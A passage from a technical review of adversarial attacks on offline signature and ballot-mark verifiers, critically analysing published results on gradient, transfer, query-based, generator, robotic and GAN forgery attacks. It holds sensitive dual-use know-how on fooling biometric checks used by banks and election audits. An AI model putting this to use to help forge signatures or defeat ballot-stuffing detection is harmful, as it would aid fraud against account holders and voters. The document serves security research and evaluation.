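Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker needs a good copy of the target's signature. The success rates also apply only if the verifier compares the forgery with the same signature that the attacker copied. Suppose the attack stops when the forgery is 0.031 from that signature, just inside the CEDAR threshold, but the bank's reference is another genuine signature, 0.02 from the one the attacker copied. The forgery could then be up to 0.051 from the bank's reference, far enough for the verifier to reject it. Aiming well inside the threshold, or at several genuine signatures at once, might solve this, but they test neither.

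### Why the standard attacks scored zero

Guo and colleagues write that they know of no earlier attack designed for verifiers trained with contrastive loss, although Jahangir, Malik and Shafait had studied Siamese verifiers the year before in *Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Siamese Signature Verification Networks* (2023). For comparison, Guo and colleagues adapted six attacks built for classifiers, all of which had a false-acceptance rate of 0% on both datasets. Adding the style loss to PGD raised its rate to at most 2.01%.

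They attribute this to the clean backgrounds of signature images, which make added noise stand out. They argue that the noise can make local details match but also disrupts how the network processes the image's overall scale. Their own attack avoids this problem because it leaves the strokes mostly unchanged.

Two results give good reason to doubt that noise on blank paper is the main obstacle. The signatures in the 2019 experiments also had clean backgrounds, and some came from CEDAR, yet Carlini-Wagner got almost every skilled forgery past the per-user classifiers. Guo and colleagues also ran a version of PGD that could change only the ink. If background noise were the main obstacle, some of these forgeries should have been accepted, but none were. Guo and colleagues read this as support for the part of their explanation about scale, but they don't measure scale separately.

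The false-rejection results in the same experiments suggest a different problem. This table gives the percentage of genuine signatures that the verifier rejected after each attack, where $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed change to a pixel.

| Attack | CEDAR, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | CEDAR, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | Bengali, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | Bengali, $\epsilon = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient, one step | 100 | 100 | 81.44 | 98.84 |
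| Fast gradient, repeated | 20.51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeated, with momentum | 0 | 100 | 86.81 | 100 |
| PGD | 0.07 | 44.57 | 68.42 | 100 |
| PGD, ink only | 100 | 100 | 72.60 | 20.34 |

On CEDAR, a single gradient step with the small budget succeeded every time, while 50 rounds of PGD with the same budget succeeded in about 1 in 1,400 attempts (0.07%). PGD with a step size of 0.01 can reach the edge of that budget in five rounds, so it should do at least about as well as the single step. Restricting PGD to the ink raised its success rate to 100%, even though the unrestricted version could make the same changes. On the Bengali signatures, the ink-only version did much worse with six times the budget, which shouldn't happen if an attack uses its budget well.

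The Carlini-Wagner settings are also odd. Hafemann and colleagues searched for the best constant $c$ for each image, but Guo and colleagues used two fixed values, 0 and 0.1 (the text of the paper gives the second as 1). In the usual formula, $c = 0$ leaves only the penalty on the size of the change, so the best change is none. That fits the 0% rejection rate for genuine CEDAR signatures, but not the 57.98% rate for Bengali ones. The paper calls $c = 0$ the aggressive setting, so perhaps $c$ multiplies the size penalty in its version of the formula. But then removing the penalty reduced the attack's success rate on CEDAR from 100% to 0%, which is just as strange.

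A plausible cause is the way the attacks used the contrastive loss. A standard untargeted attack increases the loss for the correct label, which for a forgery is "non-matching". Beyond the margin, that loss is flat. At distance 1.2, for example, both the loss and its gradient are 0, so the attack has no gradient to follow. An attack can avoid this by labelling the pair as matching and decreasing $D^2$, which has a useful gradient at any distance.

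Flat gradients can't explain everything, though. If the Bengali verifier accepted about a third of the forgeries unaltered, many others must have been only just outside the threshold, well within the margin. Almost any attack that moved forgeries roughly toward the reference should have got a few of these accepted. Instead, every standard attack succeeded on 0 of 9,433 at both budgets, which suggests that the attacks moved the forgeries away from the reference. An implementation that increased the distance for both kinds of pair would cause many false rejections and no false acceptances, which is the pattern in the results. Checking the label and sign used for the false-acceptance baselines in the paper's linked code would settle the question.

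The best evidence that ordinary gradient attacks work here is the team's own method without style transfer, which succeeded on 92.32% of the CEDAR pairs. Much like Carlini-Wagner, it minimises the size of the change plus a term that pushes the image across the threshold and then drops to zero. Its advantages over the standard attacks were that it had no hard limit on the change and used loss weights chosen separately for each dataset. But if pixels run from 0 to 1, the standard attacks' larger budget allowed changes of about 77 grey levels per pixel, so the limit is unlikely to have been their problem.

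Style transfer probably does help, since it added 7 points on CEDAR and 18 on the Bengali signatures, but the claim that it makes the difference between failure and success is much weaker. In *Building trustworthy computer vision*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Guo (2025) warns that the limited success of existing false-acceptance attacks creates a false sense of security, a warning that also applies to these zeros.

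### A generator that alters both images

The 2024 attack runs a new optimisation for each forgery. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, trained a network to produce the change in one pass. (This is a different Zhao from the author of the 2020 study of random inputs.) The 2026 attack's main target was MarkMatch, which is designed to detect ballot stuffing by comparing two hand-filled ballot marks and judging whether the same person made both.

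MarkMatch turns each mark into a vector of 64 numbers, scales it to length 1 and takes the dot product of the two vectors, which is their cosine similarity. It divides this by 0.07 to get a score $\ell$, then converts the score to a probability with a sigmoid function. The pair counts as matching if the probability exceeds 0.9962, which corresponds to a score of $\ln(0.9962/0.0038) \approx 5.57$. This is equivalent to a threshold on the distance $D$ between the vectors, because vectors of length 1 satisfy $D^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them.

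The generator takes one image and outputs a change to it. The attack applies it separately to both images in a pair. In training, with equal weights for both kinds of pair, the main loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\big(\ell_i^{\text{attacked}} - \ell_i^{\text{clean}}\big),$$

with $a_i = 1$ for matching pairs and $-1$ for non-matching ones. Minimising it lowers the scores of matching pairs and raises those of non-matching pairs. No pixel value may change by more than 16 grey levels, and the $L_2$ limit of 2.5 works out at an RMSE of at most 7.2 per colour value. Lifting the $L_2$ limit barely affected the result but left more visible colour artefacts.

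Training the generator requires the verifier's gradients, so the attacker needs white-box access at that stage. Zhao and colleagues describe the attack itself as black-box because the trained generator needs nothing from the verifier. They trained it on 1,578 pairs from MarkMatch's test set and tested it on the other 394. They split the pairs at random, so marks by one person may appear in both sets.

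| Verifier | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Non-matching pairs accepted after, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarkMatch | 95.4 | 38.6 | 23 |
| Siamese SigNet | 100 | 50.0 | 0 |
| SigScatNet | 98.2 | 32.4 | 35 |
| CEDAR DenseNet | 97.0 | 50.1 | 0 |

SigScatNet is a 2023 Siamese signature verifier, and the DenseNet model is another verifier tested on CEDAR signatures. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the accuracies. With equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs,

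$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q),$$

where $p$ is the share of matching pairs that the verifier accepts and $q$ is the share of non-matching pairs that it rejects. A verifier that rejects everything has $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, so it scores exactly 50%. The result for Siamese SigNet could therefore mean that the attack caused no false acceptances whatsoever. It could also mean that the verifier accepted everything, and the accuracy alone can't tell these apart.

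On MarkMatch, the share of matching pairs accepted ($p$) and the share of non-matching pairs rejected ($q$) add up to 0.772. Even if the verifier rejected every matching pair, $q$ could be no higher than 0.772, so it accepted at least about 23% of the non-matching pairs. Before the attack it can't have accepted more than about 9%, so the generator caused new false acceptances. The figure for SigScatNet assumes that the signature pairs were balanced like the ballot marks, which the paper doesn't state.

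Zhao and colleagues say that the attack completely reverses the similarity structure, which is true on average. The mean score of matching pairs fell from 9.99 to −2.48, while that of non-matching pairs rose from 0.64 to 3.34. But 3.34 is still below the threshold of 5.57, so the average non-matching pair would still be rejected. Most of the lost accuracy therefore probably came from false rejections, as the 2019 results also suggest. How the generator achieves the reversal is unclear, since it receives one image at a time and no information about whether the other image matches. The paper doesn't investigate this, and separate error rates for the two kinds of pair would be a good start.

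### Who can alter the reference

Guo and colleagues changed only the questioned signature. Zhao and colleagues changed both images in every pair and didn't test altering just one, so their accuracies don't apply to a forger who submits a cheque but can't alter the signature the bank has on file. Their attack would probably be weaker with only one image altered, because it could move only one of the two embeddings.

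To alter a victim's stored signature, the attacker needs access to the bank's systems. They could change the stored file or intercept data moving between two parts of the system. Hafemann and colleagues suggest using encryption to prevent this.

Customers could alter their own reference signature more easily. If a bank lets them enrol by uploading a photo of it, they could alter that photo and later alter a signature on a cheque as well. This could help them disown a payment, but it does not give them access to anyone else's account.

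Ballot marks are different because neither image is a stored reference. Someone who fills in a stack of ballots makes both marks in many of the pairs and wants the software to attribute them to different people, so altering both images makes sense for this attacker. However, the generator edits pixels directly, while a ballot stuffer controls the paper and not the scan. Zhao and colleagues didn't print any of the altered marks.

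### Random transformations and a query attack

Zhao and colleagues also tried a simple defence, which applies random transformations to the images before the comparison. It raised accuracy on attacked pairs from 36.3% to 48.0% and lowered accuracy on clean pairs only from 95.4% to 93.9%. On attacked pairs, though, the verifier still did slightly worse than one that rejects everything. Zhao and colleagues don't say which transformations they used. An attacker who knew them could include them when training the generator, and might make the attack more effective again.

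For comparison, the team ran three other attacks on MarkMatch. A version of PGD guided by an image-generating model reduced accuracy to 66.0%, and changes computed on a substitute verifier reduced it to 73.6%. The third attack used only the verifier's outputs. It made small random changes to the input and estimated the gradient from how the output changed. This reduced accuracy by only 3.5 points, to 91.9%, and took 5.7 hours and 851,904 queries for 1,972 pairs, or 432 per pair (the paper gives 428). The paper also lists an "overall attack success" of 0.656 for this attack without defining it, and that figure is hard to reconcile with the small drop in accuracy.

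A bank might well notice hundreds of queries about one signature. But 432 queries are few for estimating a gradient over two images with 7,803 colour values each, so the weak result is little evidence of how an attacker would do with more queries.

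## Attacks without access to the verifier

A bank is unlikely to publish its verifier's weights, so most attackers would have to work without them. In 2019, Hafemann and colleagues measured how much this reduces an attacker's success. An attacker who trained a substitute network on other people's signatures could still get 60 to 64% of genuine signatures rejected, but got only about 2% of skilled forgeries and no random forgeries accepted.

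### What an attacker may lack

To copy a writer-dependent verifier exactly, an attacker needs the target's reference signatures, the other people's signatures used as negative examples, the classifier's type and weights, and the feature extractor. An attacker with none of these may still be able to submit images and see whether the verifier accepts them.

Hafemann and colleagues treat the target's signatures separately from everyone else's because they are harder to replace. Someone attacking a photo classifier without its training data can collect similar photos elsewhere. Someone attacking a signature verifier can likewise get thousands of strangers' signatures from research collections, but needs old cheques or letters to get the target's own.

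The 2019 experiments cover two levels of incomplete knowledge about the verifier. In the hidden-signatures setting, the attacker has the feature extractor and all its weights and knows what kind of SVM the bank uses, but has none of the SVM's training signatures. Instead, the attacker uses other genuine signatures by the target and negative examples from people who aren't enrolled.

In the hidden-network setting, the attacker also lacks the trained feature extractor. They know its architecture and training procedure, and train their own version on signatures from different people. The bank's network was trained on signatures from writers 350 to 614 of the GPDS collection, and the attacker's on those from writers 615 to 881.

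Even the attacker who cannot see the network has several genuine signatures by the target, so these experiments do not test attacks on a customer whose signature the attacker has never seen.

### Attacking a substitute

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute verifier (the surrogate) for the target, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting image to the real verifier. The attacker sends the real verifier nothing beforehand, so a bank would see one cheque and nothing unusual before it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) explicitly rules out earlier queries in its work on image classifiers, and *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) allows only a single attempt against recorded pen movement.

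Whether the image works depends on how far the change also moves the real verifier's score. For a small change $\delta$ to a genuine signature,

$$\Delta s \approx -\lVert\delta\rVert_2\,\lVert\nabla_X s\rVert_2\cos\theta,$$

where $s$ is the real verifier's score and $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the direction that lowers this score fastest. With a perfect copy of the verifier, the one-step attack has $\cos\theta = 1$, apart from the effect of clipping. A poor surrogate gives a smaller value.

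The table shows how attack success against one verifier design changed as the attacker had less information. The figures are percentages of successful attacks on the network trained on writers 350 to 614, with the linear SVM first and the RBF SVM second.

| Attack | Everything known | Hidden signatures | Hidden network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, genuine signature rejected | 100 / 100 | 95.4 / 97.7 | 60.3 / 64.4 |
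| Carlini-Wagner, genuine signature rejected | 100 / 100 | 78.2 / 85.6 | 6.9 / 9.2 |
| One step, skilled forgery accepted | 40.8 / 34.5 | 29.3 / 27.6 | 2.3 / 1.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner, skilled forgery accepted | 100 / 100 | 66.7 / 83.9 | 2.3 / 1.7 |
| One step, random forgery accepted | 2.9 / 1.7 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 0 / 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, random forgery accepted | 98.9 / 96.0 | 42.5 / 68.4 | 0 / 0 |

Hafemann and colleagues also ran the hidden-signatures test on their main network, trained on 531 writers. With that network, the one-step attack caused 97.1% and 97.7% of genuine signatures to be rejected, and the Carlini-Wagner attack caused 80.1% and 91.8% to be rejected.

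Hiding the reference signatures therefore protects a bank very little if the attacker has the feature extractor, as could happen if the bank downloads a published network and trains only the SVMs itself. The attacker would need a few of the customer's genuine signatures, and could then get most altered skilled forgeries accepted. The successful changes were not small, however, with an average RMSE of about 3 for skilled forgeries and 6 for random ones, much the same as with full knowledge.

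False acceptances transferred better with the RBF kernel than with the linear one. A plausible reason is that an RBF verifier accepts signatures close to the target's genuine ones in feature space, and the target's other genuine signatures lie in roughly the same place. With a linear SVM, the altered forgery can end up in an empty region on the accepted side of the surrogate's boundary. The bank's boundary, which is learned from different negative examples, may well exclude that region.

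The hand-designed CLBP features have no learned weights, so an attacker who knows their settings can rebuild them exactly. Only the hidden-signatures setting therefore applies to them. With the RBF kernel, both gradient-free attacks still caused 82% of genuine signatures to be rejected, but neither got any forgeries accepted. With the linear SVM, they caused 43 to 44% of genuine signatures to be rejected and 22 to 29% of forgeries to be accepted.

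The 82% for the decision-based attack deserves little weight. In the full-knowledge runs against this RBF verifier, the attack changed pixels by an average of a billionth of a grey level. On blank paper, a pixel and its neighbours have equal values, so a difference of any size between them can change CLBP's pattern counts. Saving the image in an ordinary file would round away changes this small.

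### Why the stronger attack transfers worse

Carlini-Wagner is the best of the four attacks when the attacker has full knowledge. When the network is hidden, it causes false rejections in only 7 to 9% of cases, compared with 60 to 64% for the crude one-step attack. Hafemann and colleagues note that iterative attacks also transferred less well than single-step ones in earlier work on photo classifiers.

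Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the changes. Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, which leaves little margin for differences between the surrogate and the real verifier. The one-step attack makes a change of fixed size, usually well beyond what is needed to fool the surrogate. In the hidden-network setting, its successful changes had an RMSE of 4.3, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for Carlini-Wagner.

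Suppose a genuine signature scores 0.5 above the threshold. If a long step would lower the score by 2 when perfectly aimed, it succeeds as long as $\cos\theta$ is above 0.25. A short step that would lower the score by only 0.6 when perfectly aimed needs $\cos\theta$ above 0.83, so the surrogate has to match the verifier closely.

An iterative attack may also overfit to the surrogate. Each step follows the surrogate's gradient at a new point and picks up some detail specific to that network. The 2019 results don't separate the effect of overfitting from that of size, because the iterative attack also made the smaller changes. Two simple tests would be to triple the finished Carlini-Wagner changes and submit them again, or to raise the margin $\kappa$, which stayed at 1 throughout.

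Stronger attacks generally transfer worse when the goal is false rejection, but not when it is false acceptance in the hidden-signatures setting. There, the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack got 43 to 68% of random forgeries accepted, while the one-step attack got about 1%. The one-step attack seldom produces a false acceptance even on the surrogate, so it has almost none to transfer.

Results also vary between datasets. On MCYT-75, the one-step attack in the hidden-network setting made the verifier reject 38 to 43% of genuine signatures, well below the overall figure. Signatures in this dataset already needed a larger change to be rejected, so a step of fixed length left a smaller margin.

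### Why different people make a worse surrogate

Hafemann and colleagues contrast their hidden-network results with those on photo classifiers, where attacks transfer well between networks trained on different samples of the same classes. If two such networks must tell cats from buses, both need features that distinguish these classes, and a change that damages those features in one network will often damage them in the other.

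SigNet learns its features by telling its training writers apart. One group of 265 people might differ mostly in slant and the size of their loops, another in how they join letters. These examples are invented, but they show how two networks with the same architecture could end up sensitive to different details of the same signature. The gradient of the linear SVM's score makes the consequence clearer:

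$$\nabla_X s = J_\phi(X)^{\mathsf T}\,\mathbf{w}.$$

The matrix $J_\phi(X)$ describes how each feature changes with each pixel. An attacker in the hidden-signatures setting knows this matrix exactly and only has to approximate the weights $\mathbf{w}$. When the network is hidden too, the attacker has to approximate both.

This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment lacks a control that would confirm it. The attacker's network was trained on different writers from the bank's, and in a separate training run. Hafemann and colleagues didn't train a second network on other signatures by the bank's writers. If attacks from such a network also transferred poorly, the difference in writers wouldn't be the main cause.

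A real attacker might have even less success. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that research on image classifiers overestimates how well attacks transfer, because attackers often get help that a true outsider would lack, such as the target's training data or its number of classes. The hidden-network attacker also gets some help of this kind, since both networks have the same architecture and training procedure and learned from the GPDS collection.

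Some of the false rejections may depend little on the surrogate. Simulated annealing caused them in 51 to 54% of cases with hidden signatures and 49 to 51% with a hidden network. If annealing works mainly by greying the blank paper, the choice of surrogate should matter little. The decision-based attack, which ends up much closer to the original image, caused them in 40 to 48% of cases with hidden signatures but only about 19% with a hidden network.

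It would therefore help to know how often random noise of the same strength gets a genuine signature rejected. Without that figure, it's hard to say how much of the one-step attack's 60% depends on the surrogate's gradient. The attack must do more than grey the paper, since most of the false rejections it caused with full knowledge of the verifier remained after the background was removed.

### Asking the verifier itself

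A query attack uses the real verifier's outputs instead of a surrogate. If the verifier returns its score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by brightening one pixel at a time and recording how the score changes. Estimating one gradient for a signature image takes about 33,000 queries, and an attack needs many gradients.

A cheaper method adds $n$ random patterns $u_i$ to the image, each scaled by a small number $\sigma$, and averages them according to their effect on the score:

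$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s(X+\sigma u_i)-s(X)\big)\,u_i.$$

The gradient estimate gives positive weight to patterns that raise the score and negative weight to those that lower it. For independent Gaussian patterns and a roughly linear score, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of patterns and $d$ the number of pixels. With 1,000 patterns and 33,000 pixels, the cosine is 0.17, which is enough for a step in the estimated direction to move the score about 30 times as far as typical random noise of the same strength.

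A bank would more likely reveal only its decision, perhaps only by paying or returning the cheque. Simulated annealing wouldn't work here because it needs the score, but the decision-based attack would. On SigNet features, its success rate was nearly 100% for false rejection and under 4% for false acceptance, within 1,000 rounds of up to about two queries each. Hafemann and colleagues list these results under full knowledge, but the method never uses the verifier's weights, so querying the real system should give the same success rates.

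So an attacker with enough queries can get almost any genuine signature rejected without a surrogate, but those queries are hard to get. *STROKE* (2026), which attacks general image classifiers, notes that queries take time, cost money and can be rate-limited. With cheques, each query could also leave a record that the bank might notice. An attacker who could run the bank's software privately, for instance by buying the same product, would avoid this problem.

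Researchers are still working on how to search for adversarial changes. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (Duwe, 2026) applied CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, to general images using only the classifier's decisions. CMA-ES keeps a population of candidate changes and uses the better ones to guide the next round. It copes with a rugged search problem but needs many queries, because the classifier has to judge every member of the population.

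### Keeping the change inside the strokes

*Black-box Attack against Handwritten Signature Verification with Region-restricted Adversarial Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a gradient-free attack designed for signatures. It changes only the ink, because a slightly lighter patch within a pen stroke looks like ordinary variation in pressure or ink flow, while a grey speck on blank paper is easy to see.

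The search repeatedly updates the positions of the changes and, in a separate step, optimises their intensity. Separating the steps makes sense because choosing positions means picking a set of pixels from a fixed list, whereas setting intensity means raising or lowering a number.

If ink covers 5% of a 33,000-pixel image, an attack restricted to ink pixels has only 1,650 positions to choose from. This smaller search space saves queries only if ink pixels affect the score more than blank ones do. That seems likely for a network trained on clean signatures, although the sensitivity of such networks to greyed paper is a reason for doubt.

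Li and colleagues report a 92.1% success rate against a then state-of-the-art verifier, using almost invisible changes. The attack also got past background cleaning, because changes within dark strokes stay above the cut-off for faint pixels. Their claim that cleaning disables almost all earlier attacks on signature verification is too strong, since many false rejections caused by one-step attacks survived it in 2019.

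Theirs is also the first black-box attack designed around signatures, though they call it the first on handwritten signature verification of any kind. Hafemann and colleagues had already tested transfer attacks and an attack that needs only the verifier's decisions. The more important advance is stealth. The 2019 gradient-free attacks spread noise over the whole image, and cleaning removed nearly all of their effect.

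The danger of a 92.1% rate depends on whether it counts false rejections or false acceptances. A gradient-free attack with that false rejection rate on SigNet features would be no more successful than older ones, though it would be harder to see and remove. The same rate of false acceptances would be a large improvement on the 0 to 3% from 2019.

*STROKE* also uses stroke-shaped changes, but draws new ones. It covers parts of a photo with small tilted rectangles, adding them one after another to lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer. It then refines the rectangles by resampling their parameters while holding the rest fixed. The rectangles look like marks on a photo, but could pass for pen strokes on a signature. However, *STROKE* wasn't designed for handwriting, and an extra stroke might make a person read the signature differently.

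### A surrogate that concentrates on strokes

*DR-SigAttack*, a preprint on offline signature verification, uses a transfer attack and tries to improve the surrogate network. It adds a module called Triplet Attention and fine-tunes the network, so that it responds more strongly to the strokes that distinguish one writer from another.

Inside a convolutional network, an image becomes a block of numbers with three dimensions: height, width and channel (which filter produced the number). Triplet Attention has three branches, one for each pair of dimensions. Each branch summarises the block along the remaining dimension, runs a small convolution over the summary, converts the result to weights between 0 and 1, and multiplies the block by these weights. The module then averages the three outputs. One branch can emphasise a place on the signature, and the other two can emphasise a filter's output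 in a particular row or column.

The attack is conventional. It computes the gradient with respect to the input image and changes the pixel values along or against it, presumably depending on which error the attacker wants. The new idea is that changes computed on a surrogate focused on distinctive strokes should also affect other verifiers, because any good verifier has to use those strokes. In the earlier formula, the module is meant to increase $\cos\theta$. Comparing the same surrogate with and without the module, at the same perturbation size, would show whether it does.

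*DR-SigAttack* reports high success rates and strong transferability on the synthetic GPDS collection, CEDAR and BHSig260. These results seem to conflict with the hidden-network results of 2019, but both could be right, since it is much easier to attack a target through a surrogate trained on the same writers than through one trained on different writers. For a bank with private training data, the more relevant test is one where the two networks share no writers.

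The preprint also finds that its adversarial examples still work against various standard and advanced defences. If the attack was not designed to evade them, the defences are probably even weaker than this result suggests, because an attacker who knew which defence a bank used could include it in the surrogate.

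## Forgeries made by generative models and robots

An attacker can have a machine produce a whole new signature instead of altering an existing image to fool a particular verifier. If this synthetic forgery imitates the writer well, it should fool any verifier, as well as a human checker such as a bank clerk. An adversarial example exploits the model, so it doesn't have to resemble the target's signature and may fail on every other verifier. Papers often call both "adversarial attacks". The use of a generative network isn't enough to tell them apart, because such a network can also produce small adversarial changes, as in the 2026 attack on MarkMatch.

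The distinction is hardest to apply when an attacker trains a generator against the verifier's own score. Suppose the attacker has some genuine signatures $R$ by the target and trains a generator $G$ to minimise

$$L = \lambda\, d\big(G(z), R\big) - s\big(G(z)\big).$$

Here $z$ is a random input, $d$ measures how much the generated image differs from the target's handwriting, $s$ is the verifier's score and $\lambda$ sets the balance between $d$ and $s$. With a large $\lambda$, the generator has to imitate the writer, and the score only helps it improve the details. With $\lambda = 0$, it can produce anything that raises the score, including images that look nothing like a signature. People can also use a score to improve their imitations. *An assessment of dynamic signature forgery creation* found that human forgers got better at simple signatures when a commercial signature engine gave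 them a match score, though their results were still ordinary forgeries.

A practical test is to show the synthetic forgery to a separately built verifier and to a person who knows the real signature. The forgery imitates the writer if both accept it, and exploits the original verifier if only that verifier accepts it. The person is needed because adversarial examples made for one verifier sometimes fool another. Most experiments on synthetic forgeries report only how often the attacked verifier accepted them, so it is unclear how much of the success came from imitation.

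### GANs and variational autoencoders

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. In a conditional GAN, both also receive a label $y$, such as a writer's identity:

$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x\mid y)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z\mid y)\mid y))].$$

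If the discriminator gives real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the sum is $2\ln 0.9 \approx -0.21$. If it can't distinguish them and gives every image 0.5, the sum falls to $2\ln 0.5 \approx -1.39$, which is the goal of the generator's training. The generator learns to imitate only what the label specifies, so if the label is "genuine" and doesn't name the signer, it doesn't learn to imitate any particular person's signature.

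A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns by compressing and rebuilding images. An encoder turns each signature $x$ into a distribution over short codes $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. The loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(x\mid z)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so a new code drawn from that distribution usually decodes to something plausible.

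### Robots that write on paper

Bird (2022), in *Robotic and Generative Adversarial Attacks in Offline Writer-Independent Signature Verification*, used two cheap writing machines, the small Line-us robotic arm and the iDraw 2.0 plotter. Software reduced a scanned signature to the centre lines of its strokes and converted these into movement commands. The machine then wrote the signature with a pen, and Bird scanned the paper. Bird knew of no earlier attack on a verifier by robots that physically write signatures.

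The verifier was a convolutional network trained on CEDAR. It classifies a single image as genuine or forged, without a claimed identity or a reference signature, so it can only learn general signs of forgery, such as hesitant lines. Its accuracy was 87.12%. Each robot copied the same 25 signatures, and a conditional GAN generated 25 images and then 1,000. Bird then retrained the network for one epoch with another 25 signatures from each robot and from the GAN, all labelled as forgeries.

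The table adds 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Forger | Accepted before retraining | 95% interval | Accepted after | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iDraw 2.0 | 8 of 25 (32%) | 15–54% | 2 of 25 (8%) | 1–26% |
| Line-us | 6 of 25 (24%) | 9–45% | 3 of 25 (12%) | 3–31% |
| GAN, small set | 10 of 25 (40%) | 21–61% | 1 of 25 (4%) | 0–20% |
| GAN, large set | 297 of 1,000 (29.7%) | 27–33% | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 4–7% |

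The abstract of the published study, *Writer-independent signature verification; Evaluation of robotic and generative adversarial attacks* (Bird, Naser and Lotfi, 2023), gives only the 40% figure for the GAN. About 30% is the better estimate because it is based on the larger set.

Bird compares the attacks' success rates with the verifier's overall error of 12.88%, which includes rejected genuine signatures. The rate at which the verifier accepts human forgeries is a fairer baseline. The published precision of 0.855 and recall of 0.894 are consistent with a test set of 264 genuine and 264 forged signatures. On that set, the verifier would have accepted 40 of the human forgeries (15.2%) if "genuine" was the positive class, or 28 (10.6%) if "forged" was.

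If the verifier accepted robot copies at the same rate as human forgeries, 15.2%, it would still accept 6 or more out of 25 about one time in six, so the Line-us result is weak evidence that this robot forges better than people do. It would accept 8 or more only about 3% of the time, so the evidence for iDraw is stronger. The two robots' results are too close to rank them. The drop from 6 to 3 for Line-us after retraining could easily be chance, but the GAN's drop from 297 to 50 is too large for that. However, Bird does not report how often the retrained network rejected genuine signatures, so it may have accepted fewer forgeries simply because it became stricter with all signatures.

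The robots imitated particular writers, and a person could mistake their copies for genuine signatures. A verifier that compares signatures with a reference might accept these copies far more often than Bird's verifier did, since they follow the strokes of a genuine signature. Bird's preprocessing also reduced every image to black and white, which removed the grey levels that can hint at pen pressure and speed. A verifier that kept the grey levels might catch more of the robots' copies.

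Bird trained the GAN with the labels "real" and "forged" but no signers' names, so its images are not forgeries of any particular person's signature. Some contain what looks like a letter, but Bird describes the late outputs as generalised clouds of pixels. The 30% acceptance rate is therefore better evidence of how the verifier handles unfamiliar images than of successful forgery. Testing the verifier on random noise as well would have helped to show this.

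### When noise beats the generator

Ngo, Kumar and Cao (2023), in *Deep Generative Attacks and Countermeasures for Data-Driven Offline Signature Verification*, included random noise. The July 2024 revision attacked writer-dependent verifiers built on three standard image networks: DenseNet201, ResNet152V2 and Xception. Each network supplied the features, and a small classifier for each person was trained on two-thirds of that person's genuine signatures and two-thirds of the skilled forgeries of them, though a bank would rarely have such forgeries.

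They trained a VAE and a conditional GAN on the human forgeries and made nine synthetic versions of each forgery. For the noise attack, they filled 5,000 images with random black and white pixels. The table gives the percentage of false acceptances for DenseNet201, ResNet152V2 and Xception, in that order.

| Images presented | CEDAR | BHSig260 Bengali | BHSig260 Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human forgeries | 1.36 / 5.68 / 3.41 | 0.00 / 0.80 / 0.50 | 1.81 / 3.04 / 3.75 |
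| VAE | 19.12 / 23.84 / 24.75 | 1.12 / 2.20 / 2.16 | 2.33 / 4.25 / 4.29 |
| Conditional GAN | 32.27 / 35.53 / 37.17 | 24.72 / 32.31 / 39.32 | 21.29 / 22.08 / 21.05 |
| Random noise | 30.50 / 55.58 / 52.30 | 46.94 / 61.64 / 41.52 | 46.90 / 44.62 / 32.22 |

According to the abstract, synthetic signatures raised false acceptance to between 19.12% and 61.64%. The upper figure comes from random noise, though, and the highest rate for a generative model was 39.32%. The range also leaves out the VAE's results on the Bengali and Hindi signatures, which were all below 5%. Noise was falsely accepted more often than the GAN's signatures in eight of the nine comparisons, so the GAN's success is poor evidence that it had learned to forge.

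Ngo and colleagues explain the results by the SSIM between each synthetic image and the human forgery it came from. The VAE's images averaged 0.94 on the Bengali and Hindi signatures and 0.51 on CEDAR, while the GAN's averages were between 0.10 and 0.13. Across the experiments, SSIM and false acceptance had a correlation of −0.86, so the verifiers tended to accept more images when the images resembled the human forgeries less. The researchers infer that these less similar images are closer to the genuine signatures.

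The correlation is probably real, but the inference doesn't follow. An image can be far from a forgery without being near a genuine signature. Random noise, for example, is far from both. SSIM also compares images position by position, so a good forgery that is slightly shifted or differently proportioned can score low. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the tiny p-value suggests. The correlation is based on 27 data points, probably from three verifiers tested on nine sets of images, which would give only nine separate SSIM averages.

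A simpler explanation is that an image unlike anything in the training data can fall on either side of a classifier's boundary, a weakness that Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar found in other biometric systems in 2020. Ngo and colleagues took the noise attack from that line of work. A network probably represents 5,000 noise images in much the same way, so some people's classifiers may accept nearly all of them and others almost none. Comparing acceptance rates across people would test this.

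The VAE results fit this explanation too. On the Bengali and Hindi signatures, the VAE nearly reproduced the human forgeries, and the verifiers accepted its images only slightly more often than those forgeries. On CEDAR, its images differed more from the training data, and the verifiers accepted them more often.

A fully automatic system might still pay out on the noise. But about half the pixels in a noise image are ink, far more than in any signature, so a simple check on the amount of ink would stop it.

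### Retraining on synthetic forgeries

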